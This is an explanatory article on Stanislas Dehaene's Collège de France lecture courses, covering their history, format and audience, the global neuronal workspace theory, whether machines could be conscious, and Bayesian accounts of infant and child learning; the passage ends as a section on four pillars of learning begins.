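# Stanislas Dehaene's Collège de France lecture courses on consciousness, learning and artificial intelligence

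## What are these lecture courses, and whom do they reach?

Stanislas Dehaene, a French cognitive neuroscientist, has lectured at the Collège de France in Paris since 2006. His subject is how the brain reads, counts, learns and becomes aware of what it perceives. By March 2026 he had given eighteen courses, open to anybody and free online. Most are about people, and artificial intelligence comes up mainly for comparison.

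Unlike most universities, the Collège de France has no student body of its own and issues no diplomas. It asks only that listeners arrive a few minutes early, since some lectures fill the room. King Francis I appointed its first royal lecturers in 1530 to teach subjects that the university did not yet admit, according to the Collège de France's *The Institution and Its History*. Its fifty or so professors elect each new colleague for the importance and originality of the candidate's work, and candidates need no degree. The Collège de France (2017) told doctoral schools that its teaching changes every year, so a student can attend for several years without hearing the same course twice. The city guide Sortiraparis describes a stronger requirement in *Did you know you can take free courses*, that professors must present original research each year. A lecturer under that rule can't repeat an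 introductory course each year, which is probably why Dehaene's lectures stay so close to his laboratory's current work.

Dehaene trained in mathematics, took a doctorate in cognitive psychology and then built models of neurons with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, with whom he still collaborates. According to Collège de France's *Stanislas Dehaene*, he took up a newly created chair in Experimental Cognitive Psychology in September 2005, after nearly ten years as a research director at Inserm, the French medical research institute. He was forty. He also directs the Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit (Unicog), which belongs jointly to Inserm and the atomic energy commission (CEA) and is housed in NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre at Saclay, south of Paris. UC San Diego's *Stanislas Dehaene* dates his directorship from 2001, while Le Monde's *Stanislas Dehaene, des neurosciences aux sciences de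 l'éducation* (2018) dates the unit's founding to 2002. CEA's *Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit* (2023) lists five teams, which work on language, infant development, the dynamics of cognition, neuromodulation and the brain's computations. Many of the experiments in the lectures come from this laboratory.

When Dehaene discusses machines in the lectures, they are usually deep networks, which are computer models made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by the strength of the connection it arrived through, adds up the results and passes a number to the layer above. The strengths are random at the start, so the output is useless. Training consists of repeatedly feeding in examples, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusting the strengths to reduce the error. The network learns to recognise a cat or finish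 a sentence without anyone writing a rule for it, and what it learns is stored in the strengths. Today's chatbots are deep networks, and so are the image-recognition programs that Dehaene's laboratory has compared with people and baboons.

### Eighteen courses in twenty years

In his opening lecture, on 27 April 2006, Dehaene explained what he wanted from psychology. In *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, the chair's chapter in the Collège's yearbook, he describes the aim as general laws of thought, expressed in mathematics and computer models and as formal as those of physics. He held that a psychological law written as an algorithm remains poorly understood until somebody ties it to the nervous system. His example was mental arithmetic. Infants and many animals have a rough sense of number that follows simple mathematical laws, and researchers had found neurons coding for number in animals,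 in regions that correspond to the ones active in humans. He then argued that consciousness too is open to experiment, because a researcher can make a conscious perception appear or disappear at will.

Number and consciousness both became courses within four years. The table follows the Collège de France's dated list of the chair's events.

| When | Subject |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2006 | Opening lecture: towards a science of mental life |
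| May–June 2006 | Brain imaging in cognitive psychology |
| April–June 2007 | The brain mechanisms of reading |
| February–April 2008 | Cognitive foundations of elementary arithmetic |
| January–March 2009 | The cognitive unconscious and subliminal operations |
| January–February 2010 | Access to consciousness |
| January–February 2011 | Introspection and metacognition |
| January–February 2012 | The statistical brain: the Bayesian revolution |
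| January–February 2013 | The baby statistician: Bayesian theories of learning |
| 2013–2014 | *No lectures* |
| January–March 2015 | Cognitive foundations of school learning |
| January–February 2016 | Brain representation of linguistic structures |
| February–March 2017 | Speech, music, mathematics: the languages of the brain |
| January–February 2018 | The origins of language and the uniqueness of the human species |
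| January–February 2019 | Brain imaging and the decoding of mental representations |
| September–October 2020 | The influence of language and symbols on perception and cognition (*planned for spring 2020, delayed by Covid-19*) |
| 2021–2022 | *No lectures* |
| January–February 2023 | Which neural code for mental representations? |
| January–March 2024 | Elementary mathematical objects: shapes, patterns and graphs |
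| January–February 2025 | The perception of graphs |
| February–March 2026 | What is consciousness, and what are its brain mechanisms? |
| February–March 2027 | *Announced:* the development and teaching of mathematics |

Dehaene groups his courses by subject, and began with reading and arithmetic. The three courses from 2009 to 2011 were about consciousness: what the brain can do without it, then conscious access (when a particular piece of information enters awareness, so that the person can report it), then metacognition, a person's knowledge of their own mind. He did not lecture on consciousness again until 2026.

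In 2012 and 2013 the courses turned to learning, which Dehaene approached through Bayesian inference, meaning the revision of each hypothesis's probability according to how well it predicts the evidence. The 2015 course was about learning in the classroom. The courses of 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020 were about language and symbols. Those of 2024 and 2025 were about mathematical objects, and the 2025 course treated the reading of graphs as a case of neuronal recycling, Dehaene's hypothesis that cultural skills reuse brain circuits that evolved for something else. The courses of 2006, 2019 and 2023 were about how researchers investigate the brain's representations, and they don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

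None of the eighteen course titles mentions machines. The word appears only in two of the accompanying events: a June 2021 symposium on language in brains and machines, which Dehaene ran with the data scientist Stéphane Mallat and the linguist Luigi Rizzi, and an early 2023 seminar on mathematical intuition in humans and machines. The courses do cover machines in places. The 2020 course, for example, compared how people, baboons and deep networks perceive a square. But anyone looking for a theory of artificial intelligence will have to piece it together from courses on other subjects.

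### How a course works, and what it leaves behind

*The perception of graphics*, the Collège de France's programme for early 2025, is fairly typical in format. On six Fridays Dehaene lectured from 9:30 to 11:00, and an outside speaker then gave a seminar in the same hall until 12:30. The seminars can cover a different subject from the lectures. That year Dehaene talked about graphs, while the guests talked about sleep. Gilles Laurent of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research began with its place in evolution, and Tim Behrens finished, in English, with how the brain structures knowledge during rest. Fourteen of the eighteen courses had a seminar (the 2026 course did not), and by October 2025 the chair had also held eleven symposia. Views expressed in a seminar or symposium are the guest's own unless Dehaene takes them up himself.

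The Collège then puts the material online. For example, the archive page for the 6 March 2026 session in *Time course of conscious processing* (Dehaene, 2026) has the video, an audio file and a PDF of the slides. A written summary is supposed to follow in the yearbook, which the Collège has published since 1901.

The recording is the best evidence among these records because it has Dehaene's actual words, and the Collège de France records the vast majority of lectures in full. However, it lists Karl Friston's 2008 guest lectures on a free energy principle for the brain and a 2013 debate with guests Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander as "not recorded".

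Slides are evidence only of what Dehaene displayed. One slide from the first lecture of the latest course (Dehaene, 2026, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*) is headed "28 years of Global Neuronal Workspace" and names many collaborators. The global neuronal workspace is the theory that information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network selects it and makes it available to many specialised processes. The slide is good evidence that Dehaene presents the theory as a long collective effort, but it doesn't show how confident he sounded or what he conceded to critics in passing.

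A programme is weaker evidence still, since it shows only what was planned. On the poster for the same course, the Collège de France (2025) announced a final lecture on signatures of consciousness in spontaneous brain activity. The revised programme that the Collège de France (2026) issued in February dropped that title, moved working memory from 27 February to the final date, and gave the 27 February slot to a lecture on "distilling" the neural correlates of perception. The archive has the revised titles. Small discrepancies like this are common. For example, the chair's online list dates the 2021 symposium to 24 and 25 June, while Dehaene (2023), in *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, the yearbook chapter for 2019–2020, gives 25 and 26 June.

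The yearbook summaries are the most useful source for Dehaene's considered position, because he writes them himself, at length and with references. They also include things that a slide could not, such as an admission that the 2020 course ran short of time and cited only a few of the relevant animal and infant studies. But they appear late, and the summary of that course, Dehaene (2024), in *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, came out four years after the lectures. The next chapter, Dehaene (2025), in *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, is a single sentence stating that the course it would have covered did not take place. Collège de France's *Professor's lectures and seminars summaries* skips 2012–2013 and has nothing after 2020–2021, so the evidence for the four courses since 2023 is recordings and slides.

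The Collège de France uses automatic translation for the English version of its site, so the English titles there are no guide to Dehaene's choice of words. For example, the site has "global neural workspace" where his own slide has "neuronal". That difference is minor, but it would be unwise to base an argument on the phrasing of an English page.

### Who is listening

Dehaene began his lectures at the Collège de France in 2006. The Collège first broadcast lectures online that same year, according to its *5 Centuries of Research and Lectures* (2024). It now runs a podcast channel for his chair, and Chartable's *Experimental Cognitive Psychology* lists a feed that carried the 2013 course under English titles. He has also taught the material abroad, giving three lectures and three seminars at the University of Buenos Aires in November 2019 on learning, reading and neuronal recycling, and syntax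 in the brain.

The size of Dehaene's audience is harder to estimate because the published figures cover every chair at the Collège de France. The Collège de France (2025) counts around 100,000 attendees a year in its halls and over 10 million views and listens of its videos and podcasts. About 4 million of those are video plays, a figure that also appears in the Fondation du Collège de France's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). With about a thousand public events a year, average attendance is roughly a hundred people per event, and someone who attends six lectures is presumably counted six times. Dehaene's hall may well be fuller than average, but we can't tell from these totals.

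*Les publics du Collège de France* (Héran, 2025) reports a survey of one session for each of 52 chairs, with 4,756 usable questionnaires and a response rate of 85%. The survey included a life-science course on the perception of geometric shapes, Dehaene's subject in 2024. Of those attending in person, 63% were 65 or older, compared with 27% of French adults, and 95% lived in Paris or the surrounding region. About 79% had at least four years of higher education, although the Collège has no entry requirements. Scientific chairs drew about half as many people as literary ones, but students and researchers made up a larger share of their audience.

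The online audience had more people of working age, and 12% of respondents lived abroad. That survey is much less reliable, with 1,832 volunteers compared with 8,335 in a similar survey in 2010. Still, the lectures are open to all but draw a narrower audience in person, and the recordings probably do the most to reach people beyond specialists and retired Parisians.

Dehaene's books also carry his ideas beyond the lecture hall, but only one is certain to have come from the lectures. Lavoisier's listing for *Vers une science de la vie mentale* gives the inaugural lecture as the book's contents. *Les neurones de la lecture* (2007), published in English as *Reading in the Brain*, appeared in the same year as the course on reading. The timing suggests shared material, but Dehaene could as easily have based the lectures on the manuscript as the book on the lectures. *How We Learn* (2020), which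 argues that brains still learn better than machines, shares its title with the first Buenos Aires lecture. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Stanislas Dehaene FRS*, his books, including *Reading in the Brain* and *How We Learn*, have been translated into more than fifteen languages, so they have very likely reached people who will never listen to a ninety-minute lecture in French.

In January 2018 Dehaene also became president of France's new scientific council for education, which advises the government on scientific approaches to teaching. His Collège colleagues Gérard Berry and Esther Duflo joined the council too. Under Dehaene it launched research and published free online summaries of the evidence for teachers, some of which it turned into two books, *La Science au service de l'école* (2019) and *L'École éclairée par la science* (2021).

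Dehaene held symposia on cognitive science and education in 2012 and on teacher training in 2014. In *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, he describes his 2015 course as being about the links that the cognitive sciences have, or ought to have, with the sciences of education. He had therefore been making the case for these links in public for five years before the ministry's council existed. That may be part of why he got the job there, but the dates show only the order of events. Attendance figures can't show whether any child learns to read differently because of a lecture at the Collège. His two roles look set to overlap again soon. Collège de France's *Programme des enseignements* (2026) still lists his chair, and the course due to start on 23 February 2027 is about how children develop mathematics and how schools should teach it.

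## Do the lectures say that a machine could be conscious?

In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, the first lecture of the 2026 course, given on 6 February, Dehaene described consciousness as a computational property that machines could in principle have. His slides don't describe any existing machine as conscious. They list what is missing, mainly a way to make one piece of information available to the whole system, and a system's knowledge of its own workings.

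Dehaene reached this view through experiments on people. The claim about machines depends on those results and on the assumption that consciousness is nothing more than the right kind of processing.

### What the brain does without consciousness

In 2009 Dehaene used computers as his example of the unconscious. In the opening lecture of that year's course, *L’inconscient cognitif*, he said that once Turing, von Neumann and others had shown how a mechanism could calculate, unconscious thought became easy to imagine, and conscious thought replaced it as the hard thing to model. In the course summary he wrote that computers obviously operate without consciousness.

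He then asked how much the human brain can do in the same way. The usual method is masking, in which an experimenter flashes a word or digit for a few hundredths of a second and then shows another pattern, the mask, that keeps the person from seeing it. If the hidden item still affects the response to a visible one, the brain must have processed it.

It's easy to misjudge whether people process the meaning of a word they don't consciously see, as Dehaene explained in *Un stimulus subliminal peut-il être traité au niveau sémantique ?*. In 1996 Anthony Greenwald's team reported that the pleasant or unpleasant meaning of a hidden word biased people's judgement of a visible one. Four years later Greenwald found the flaw. The hidden word "smile" pushed people towards "unpleasant" because its letters came from "smut" and "bile", which they had already classified as visible words. Later experiments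 used words that people hadn't practised on, and some still found an effect of meaning. Electrodes in three patients also showed that the amygdala, a region involved in fear, responded to hidden threatening words.

For machines, the most interesting limit came from an experiment in which Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene hid a digit and asked people to add to it, subtract from it, compare it or name it. People did each task far better than chance even when they said the digit was invisible. But when they had to add 2 and then compare the result with 5, they did little better than chance. The brain could apparently do either step unconsciously but couldn't pass the result of one to the other.

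Dehaene calls a stimulus, such as a masked digit, subliminal if it is too weak or brief to become conscious even when the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person's attention is elsewhere. For example, someone attending to one word can miss another that appears a moment later, although their brain still processes its meaning. A stimulus becomes conscious only when it is strong enough and the person attends to it.

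### How information becomes conscious

Dehaene explains that last case with the global neuronal workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a conscious workspace in 1989, and Dehaene and Changeux suggested in 1998 how neurons could produce one.

Suppose a digit appears on a screen. Specialised processors unconsciously analyse its shape, position and value in parallel. Many such results compete to enter the workspace, and the strength of the signal and the person's attention determine which one does. About 300 milliseconds after the digit appears, the winner triggers ignition, in which neurons with long fibres, densest in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, suddenly excite one another and send signals back to the sensory areas. This broadcasts the digit to the other processors, so the person can name it, remember it or act on it. According to the theory, this availability is what we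 experience as being conscious of the digit.

In the 2010 course summary, Dehaene gave two main kinds of evidence. First, when experimenters lengthen the delay between a digit and its mask, the early brain waves grow steadily, but the P3, a later wave that starts after about 270 milliseconds, varies with people's reports of seeing the digit. Second, in ten epileptic patients with electrodes in their brains, a consciously seen word changed the signal at nearly 70% of the recorded sites in the cortex, compared with 24.4% for a hidden word.

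In *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, Dehaene (2026) softened the claim that ignition is all-or-none, accepting that it is true only as a first approximation. A hidden stimulus can go through almost all the same stages as a visible one, only more weakly and briefly. This makes ignition harder to use as a test for machines, since the boundary is a little blurred even in people.

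The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme raise the more basic objection that the theory explains report but not experience. When we look at a sunset, we seem to see far more than we could describe. Lamme thinks that local feedback between sensory areas is enough for this experience, and that access to the workspace comes afterwards. If so, what Dehaene calls preconscious is already conscious, and a workspace would let a machine report without explaining whether it felt anything.

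Dehaene replied in 2010 that the richness may be an illusion. Each part of a scene becomes available as soon as we attend to it, so we assume we were seeing it all along. In change-blindness experiments, people miss large changes to a picture if a brief flash covers the moment of change. This is good evidence that people overestimate what they can report, but weaker evidence that they experience only what they can report, because researchers mostly find out what people experience by asking them. In 2026 Dehaene still described the preconscious category as controversial.

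### Catching errors and holding memories

In *Liens entre conscience et métacognition*, Dehaene (2011) asked whether metacognition is possible without consciousness. He admitted that the question sounds strange, since it is hard to see how we could learn something about our own minds without being aware of it.

Lucie Charles, Dehaene and colleagues published an answer in 2013, and Dehaene presented it in *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient* on 13 February 2026. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and showed a mask after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then reported whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had made an error. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded electrical and magnetic signals from the participants' brains.

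The brain normally produces a signal called the error-related negativity within about 80 milliseconds of an obvious mistake. Charles and colleagues found this signal only when participants had seen the digit, even when the display was exactly the same. But participants still judged better than chance whether they had made an error on digits they hadn't seen. In the version of the experiment with hurried responses, they did so even though their answers about those digits were at chance, perhaps because the hand had moved before enough evidence built up.

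Dehaene concludes that there are two systems, one that produces a rough sense of confidence and one that detects particular errors. The sense of confidence can arise unconsciously, because any brain area that weighs evidence can also register how strong the evidence is. Detecting a particular error requires comparing what you did with what you meant to do, and if you never saw the digit, you had no conscious intention to compare. In people with schizophrenia, the unconscious sense of confidence is normal but the error signal is much weaker, which supports the distinction.

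This appears to conflict with the 2009 course, where Dehaene reported the same error signal in people who moved their eyes the wrong way and denied it. The two results are compatible if the signal requires a conscious intention but not awareness of the error. The people in the eye-movement experiment knew where they were supposed to look.

Working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, was a bigger problem for the theory. In 2001 Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache had listed keeping information in working memory over time among the functions that might require consciousness. In *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, the final lecture of the 2026 course, Dehaene described experiments in which people remembered things they hadn't consciously seen.

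Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues (2017) flashed a dot at one of 24 locations, masked it, and asked people 2.5 to 4 seconds later where it had been. They adjusted the mask so that each person saw the dot about half the time. On unseen trials people still chose the right location much more often than chance, even when a distracting stimulus appeared during the delay or when they also had to remember five digits.

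Brain recordings suggest that people were right when they said they hadn't seen the dot. Consciously holding a location in mind comes with a sustained drop in certain brain rhythms, and the researchers didn't find that drop on unseen trials, even the ones people got right. The recordings also count against the possibility that people guessed immediately and then consciously remembered the guess. If they had, the guessed location should have been detectable in brain activity throughout the delay, even on wrong answers, and it wasn't. Dehaene thinks the memory is stored in temporarily strengthened connections between neurons, with little or no continuing activity.

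In 2019 Trübutschek and colleagues used a letter partway through the delay to tell people whether to rotate the remembered location by 120 degrees, one way or the other, or leave it where it was. People again beat chance on dots they hadn't seen, but this time the rhythms dropped sharply after the letter on both seen and unseen trials. Dehaene takes this as a sign that people consciously retrieved a guess at the location and rotated that. If he is right, a dormant memory can survive without consciousness but can't be manipulated without it. His reading is reasonable, though the drop might simply reflect mental effort.

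Because of these limits, Dehaene describes conscious thought as a "human Turing machine". Alan Turing based his abstract computer on a person calculating, who has limited memory and handles one symbol at a time. Dehaene thinks this describes conscious thought rather well but the brain as a whole badly. Beneath conscious thought, a huge number of processors work in parallel, and Turing couldn't have discovered them by introspection. The workspace is a slow bottleneck that takes one result at a time and sends it wherever the next step requires. That would explain why people can add to a hidden digit or compare it, but can barely do one after the other. But some combining happens unconsciously. Simon van Gaal and colleagues found that the brain distinguishes "very happy war" from "not happy war" even when a mask hides the first two words.

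### The 2025 test of the theory

If the workspace theory is wrong about people, it's a poor guide to machines. Its best-known rival, Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, equates consciousness with how far a physical system forms a unified whole, measured by a quantity called Φ. Lucia Melloni and colleagues tested both theories in an adversarial collaboration, in which the rival camps agreed on their predictions and registered the analyses in advance. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

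The team showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for varying lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity with three methods. According to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should respond briefly when an image appears and again when it disappears. Under integrated information theory, activity and connections at the back of the brain should last as long as the image is shown.

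The prefrontal cortex responded briefly at the start, and its activity carried information about whether the image was a face or an object. It showed almost no response when the image disappeared. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, acknowledged on 27 February that only one prefrontal electrode showed this response. The team also struggled to decode a face's identity or orientation from prefrontal activity, which he put down to coarse measurements. The rival theory had problems too, since the increase in connections was short-lived. Dehaene and Tononi had represented their theories at a June 2023 workshop. According to He's report on it, *Next Frontiers in Consciousness Research*, the first results had already disappointed both sides, and a major lesson was that the theories themselves needed work.

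Dehaene replies that any physiologist would expect lasting activity at the back of the brain, because visual neurons respond even under anaesthesia, and that the experiment never tested Φ. He explains the missing second response by arguing that people probably noticed each image, moved on to other thoughts and paid no attention when it disappeared. The published protocol did predict a second response only if people consciously noticed the image disappear. But the experiment didn't check whether they had, and this condition makes the prediction very hard to refute.

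A follow-up by Dehaene, Melloni and two colleagues checks this indirectly. If an image occupies the workspace, a second task should have to wait, so they asked people to make a decision about a sound while images came and went. The appearance of an image slowed the decision a lot, even when people didn't have to do anything about the image, while its disappearance had very little effect. This supports Dehaene's explanation, although Block could accept the result and say that people went on experiencing the image after it stopped interfering with the second task.

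Dehaene has conceded more about the P3, which in 2010 was one of his main signatures of consciousness. The P3 vanishes when people see something but don't have to report it, while an earlier wave, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, still increases sharply at the threshold of seeing. He now thinks the main part of the P3 reflects further processing of information that is already conscious. He still holds that the prefrontal cortex matters, and points to 15 patients with damage there who needed a longer delay between a digit and the mask that followed it to see the digit.

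### What do machines lack?

In the lecture of 6 February, Dehaene gives the example of a car's low-fuel light. The driver notices the light and becomes aware that fuel is low. The car has also detected that fuel is low, so why do we say that the driver is aware of it and the car isn't?

Dehaene answers by distinguishing three levels of information processing. C0 is unconscious processing by specialised modules, and the car's fuel sensor is at this level. C1 is global availability, in which the system selects one piece of information and sends it to all its parts. C2 is self-monitoring, in which the system represents its own knowledge, abilities and errors. A driver has C1, because knowing that fuel is low can change the route, the conversation and the plan for the evening. A driver also has C2, and may wonder whether the fuel light is faulty.

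The scheme comes from *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, a paper that Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider published in *Science* in 2017. They used the same example of a car with its fuel light on that drives past a petrol station marked on its own navigation map. They concluded that machines of the time were mostly at C0, and that a machine with C1 and C2 would behave as though it were conscious. On the 2026 slide, Dehaene goes slightly further and calls consciousness itself something that machines could have. The argument has otherwise changed very little, although large language models arrived in between.

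That is a problem, because the slide on C1 still describes current machines as relying on "modular, special-purpose programs and databases". This was a fair description of most software in 2017, but it doesn't fit a language model, which uses one network to translate, write code and do arithmetic. A week later Dehaene noted that AI was increasingly capturing both fast and slow thinking, so he is clearly aware of the progress.

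However, being general doesn't give a machine C1. In a language model, each layer reads from a shared stream of numbers and adds its results to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones have computed. That resembles a broadcast, but nothing obviously forces the contents to compete for a single place. An agent built on a language model comes closer. It works slowly and serially, like the human Turing machine, writing down one step at a time and rereading its notes before the next, so each note is available for whatever it does afterwards.

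Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew indicators of consciousness from several theories. One indicator was a workspace with limited capacity. They judged that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that if the workspace theory is true, language agents either already meet its conditions for consciousness or could easily be made to.

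For C2, Dehaene asks for a learned, constantly updated record of the system's modules, their speed and their reliability. He also wants programs to estimate the probability that their answers are correct, and to look for another approach when they detect an error. Coding agents now routinely run tests and try another approach when one fails.

Models' knowledge of their own internal states is much patchier. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic planted the activity pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time. Because Lindsey had planted the concept, the correct answers can't be mere imitation of how people talk about themselves. But C2 in people would normally be far more reliable than this.

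Dehaene's evidence also weakens one item on his list. In the masked-digit experiment, people could judge better than chance whether they had answered correctly about digits they never saw. A program that attaches a probability to its answer may therefore be doing what the brain does unconsciously. By the standard of that experiment, a system that compares its intended action with its actual one and detects individual mistakes would be better evidence of consciousness.

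### Is the right processing enough?

Tononi would deny that a machine was conscious, even if it clearly had C1 and C2, if it ran on an ordinary digital computer. On his theory, consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, and conventional chips have very little of the required integration, whatever program they run. He describes this as a disagreement over whether consciousness is tied to functions such as working memory, and reports that the workshop came nowhere near settling it. Dehaene's criticisms of the *Nature* experiment don't settle it either, since by his own account the experiment did not test Φ.

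At the same workshop, Antonio and Hanna Damasio objected that consciousness comes from feelings such as hunger, thirst and nausea, which keep the mind informed about the state of the body. A language model has no body to keep alive, so on this view a workspace wouldn't make it conscious.

Dehaene has long been impatient with the idea that something about consciousness remains unexplained once science has explained the processing. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) called the problem empirically challenging but "conceptually simple". In 2010 Dehaene called David Chalmers's thought experiment, in which two brains are identical atom for atom but only one is conscious, a form of hidden dualism. That may be right, but it doesn't answer Tononi or the Damasios, who agree that consciousness is physical but disagree with Dehaene about which physical facts matter.

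The most useful evidence in the lectures on this question comes from crows. Dehaene cites work by Andreas Nieder and colleagues (2020), who trained crows to report whether they had seen a faint stimulus. The activity of the crows' neurons first tracked the stimulus and later the report, much as in monkeys and people. Crows don't have the layered cortex of mammals, so the pattern doesn't seem to require one particular kind of wiring. But every subject in these experiments, crows included, has been a living animal that gets hungry and has a brain made of neurons. The results therefore can't show whether a machine with the same processing but none of that biology would be conscious.

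## What do the lectures say brains learn that machines do not?

The lectures are more about how brains learn than what they learn. Dehaene thinks a child starts life with useful expectations and a good method for revising them, so a few examples are often enough. He argued this in his 2012, 2013 and 2015 courses, mostly from evidence about babies and schoolchildren. His fullest comparison with machines is in *How We Learn*, first published in French in 2018, though advances in language models have since made a good part of that comparison out of date.

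### Learning a word from three dogs

When an adult points at a dalmatian and says a word a child has never heard, the word could mean this dog, dalmatians, dogs or animals. Children usually settle on the right meaning after two or three examples, although the examples fit several meanings.

Dehaene, in *Le cerveau statisticien*, the summary of the 2012 course, explains this with Bayes' rule:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

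Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. The prior, p(h), is how plausible the hypothesis was before the data arrived. The likelihood, p(d|h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Together they give p(h|d), the plausibility of the hypothesis after the data. The last term, p(d), is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and we can update their odds by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

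Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the rule to word learning in 2007. In an example with invented numbers, a child can see 100 dogs, 10 of them dalmatians, and hears a new word used for three of the dalmatians, one after another. The child assumes at first that words for whole kinds of animal are more common than words for breeds, so the odds start at 10 to 1 against "dalmatian". The chance that the speaker picks any particular dalmatian is 1 in 10 if the word means "dalmatian" and 1 in 100 if it means "dog". Each dalmatian named therefore multiplies the odds in favor of "dalmatian" by 10. They rise to 1 to 1 after the first, 10 to 1 after the second and 100 to 1 after the third.

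A learner that only checked which meanings fit the examples could not tell whether a word meant "dalmatian" or "dog", because every dalmatian is also a dog. A Bayesian learner can favour "dalmatian", because three dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant any dog. Dehaene (2012), in *Les mécanismes Bayésiens de l’induction*, states this on a slide as a rule that automatically picks the smallest category compatible with the observations. In the example, it takes two dalmatians to overcome the prior. The calculation assumes that the speaker chose freely among everything the word covers, so three examples from a dalmatian kennel would provide almost no evidence for the narrower meaning.

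Children also learn what kind of thing a word is likely to mean. In a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues, children of 17 to 19 months heard the same made-up name for two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, size and texture. When they later heard a new name for a single new object, they applied it to other objects of the same shape. Tenenbaum calls the general effect the "blessing of abstraction". A learner can work out the principle behind a domain before its details, because every example gives evidence about the principle, and can then learn a lot from one example.

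### What babies expect from a box of balls

In his 2013 course, Dehaene looked for the same kind of reasoning in the first year of life. One of his main examples, in the lecture *L'apprentissage bayésien*, was an experiment on 8-month-olds by Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia. An experimenter closed her eyes, drew five balls from a box the baby couldn't see into, and then revealed the box's contents. If she had drawn four red balls and one white, the babies looked longer at a mostly white box than at a mostly red one. When she took the balls from her pocket instead, the babies showed no preference, so they weren't simply reacting to a mismatch of colours.

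Dehaene (2013), in *Le sens des probabilités chez l'enfant*, described an experiment in which Ernő Téglás, Luca Bonatti and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a container with three identical objects and one odd one bouncing around inside. Babies looked longer when the odd object came out. When a barrier trapped the three identical objects, the result reversed. In a later version, the researchers hid the container just before an object left it. After a very short wait, babies expected whichever object had been nearest the exit. After two seconds, they expected one of the more numerous kind, which is sensible, since by then the objects could have moved anywhere.

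These babies seem to combine probability with some physics, such as the fact that solid objects don't pass through barriers. They hadn't watched hundreds of draws and counted the outcomes.

The effects are rather fragile, though. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a conceptual replication of the box experiment with infants of 12 to 17 months, found a small-to-medium effect of about a third of a standard deviation. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed babies of 8 to 11 months a ball being drawn from a box in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. The babies looked at the whole scene for about as long in each case, even when the draw should have been impossible. Their gaze at particular parts of the scene did vary with the odds, but that is weaker evidence because there are many parts to choose from.

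It is harder to say whether any of this is inborn, since babies could have learned it from watching objects during their first eight months. Some evidence comes from younger babies. The brains of sleeping newborns, and even of babies born after six and a half months of pregnancy, respond when a repeated "ba" changes to "ga", but that takes much simpler prediction. In *Le bébé statisticien*, Dehaene calls his own hypothesis speculative and says only that a fast inference mechanism may be there from the start.

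The inborn part could also be quite general. Dehaene describes a simulation by Noah Goodman and colleagues in which a program learned the principle of cause and effect from data about as fast as if they had built the principle in, but it needed a way to handle probabilities and combine ideas into formulas. Dehaene calls this a compromise between Noam Chomsky, who thought children are born with the principles of grammar, and Jean Piaget, who thought they construct even their idea of chance.

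### Can a Bayesian model explain anything?

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that such models are too flexible. A researcher chooses the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and can adjust them until the model matches almost any behaviour. In the dalmatian example, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the child would have favoured "dog" after two examples and been undecided after three.

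The best reply in the lectures is Téglás's model. It simulates the objects moving at random, subject to solidity and continuity, and calculates how surprising each outcome is. According to Dehaene, the same model accounts for Xu and Garcia's results, and for several experiments on how babies track hidden objects, with no extra assumptions. That's much better than fitting a new model to each experiment. But those results were already known, and correctly predicting a new one would be more convincing.

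Adults are harder to reconcile with the theory, because Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often reason badly about probability. Dehaene suggests that the errors may arise in the decision rather than in the estimate of probability, that the brain may only approximate Bayes' rule, or that conscious verbal reasoning may be worse at this than unconscious perception. Any of these could be true. But if good reasoning counts as evidence for the theory and bad reasoning doesn't count against it, Bowers and Davis have a point that the theory is hard to disprove.

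One of his explanations does make a testable prediction. Tevye Krynski and Tenenbaum proposed that people go wrong when a problem leads them to imagine the wrong causes. When they changed one sentence in a problem to make the right causes clear, people's answers improved.

### Four pillars, and their counterparts in machines

In slides headed *L’engagement actif, la curiosité, et la correction des erreurs*, Dehaene lists four factors that determine how fast and how easily people learn: attention, active engagement, feedback and consolidation. The 2015 course explains how each works in the brain, and each has at least a partial counterpart in machine learning.

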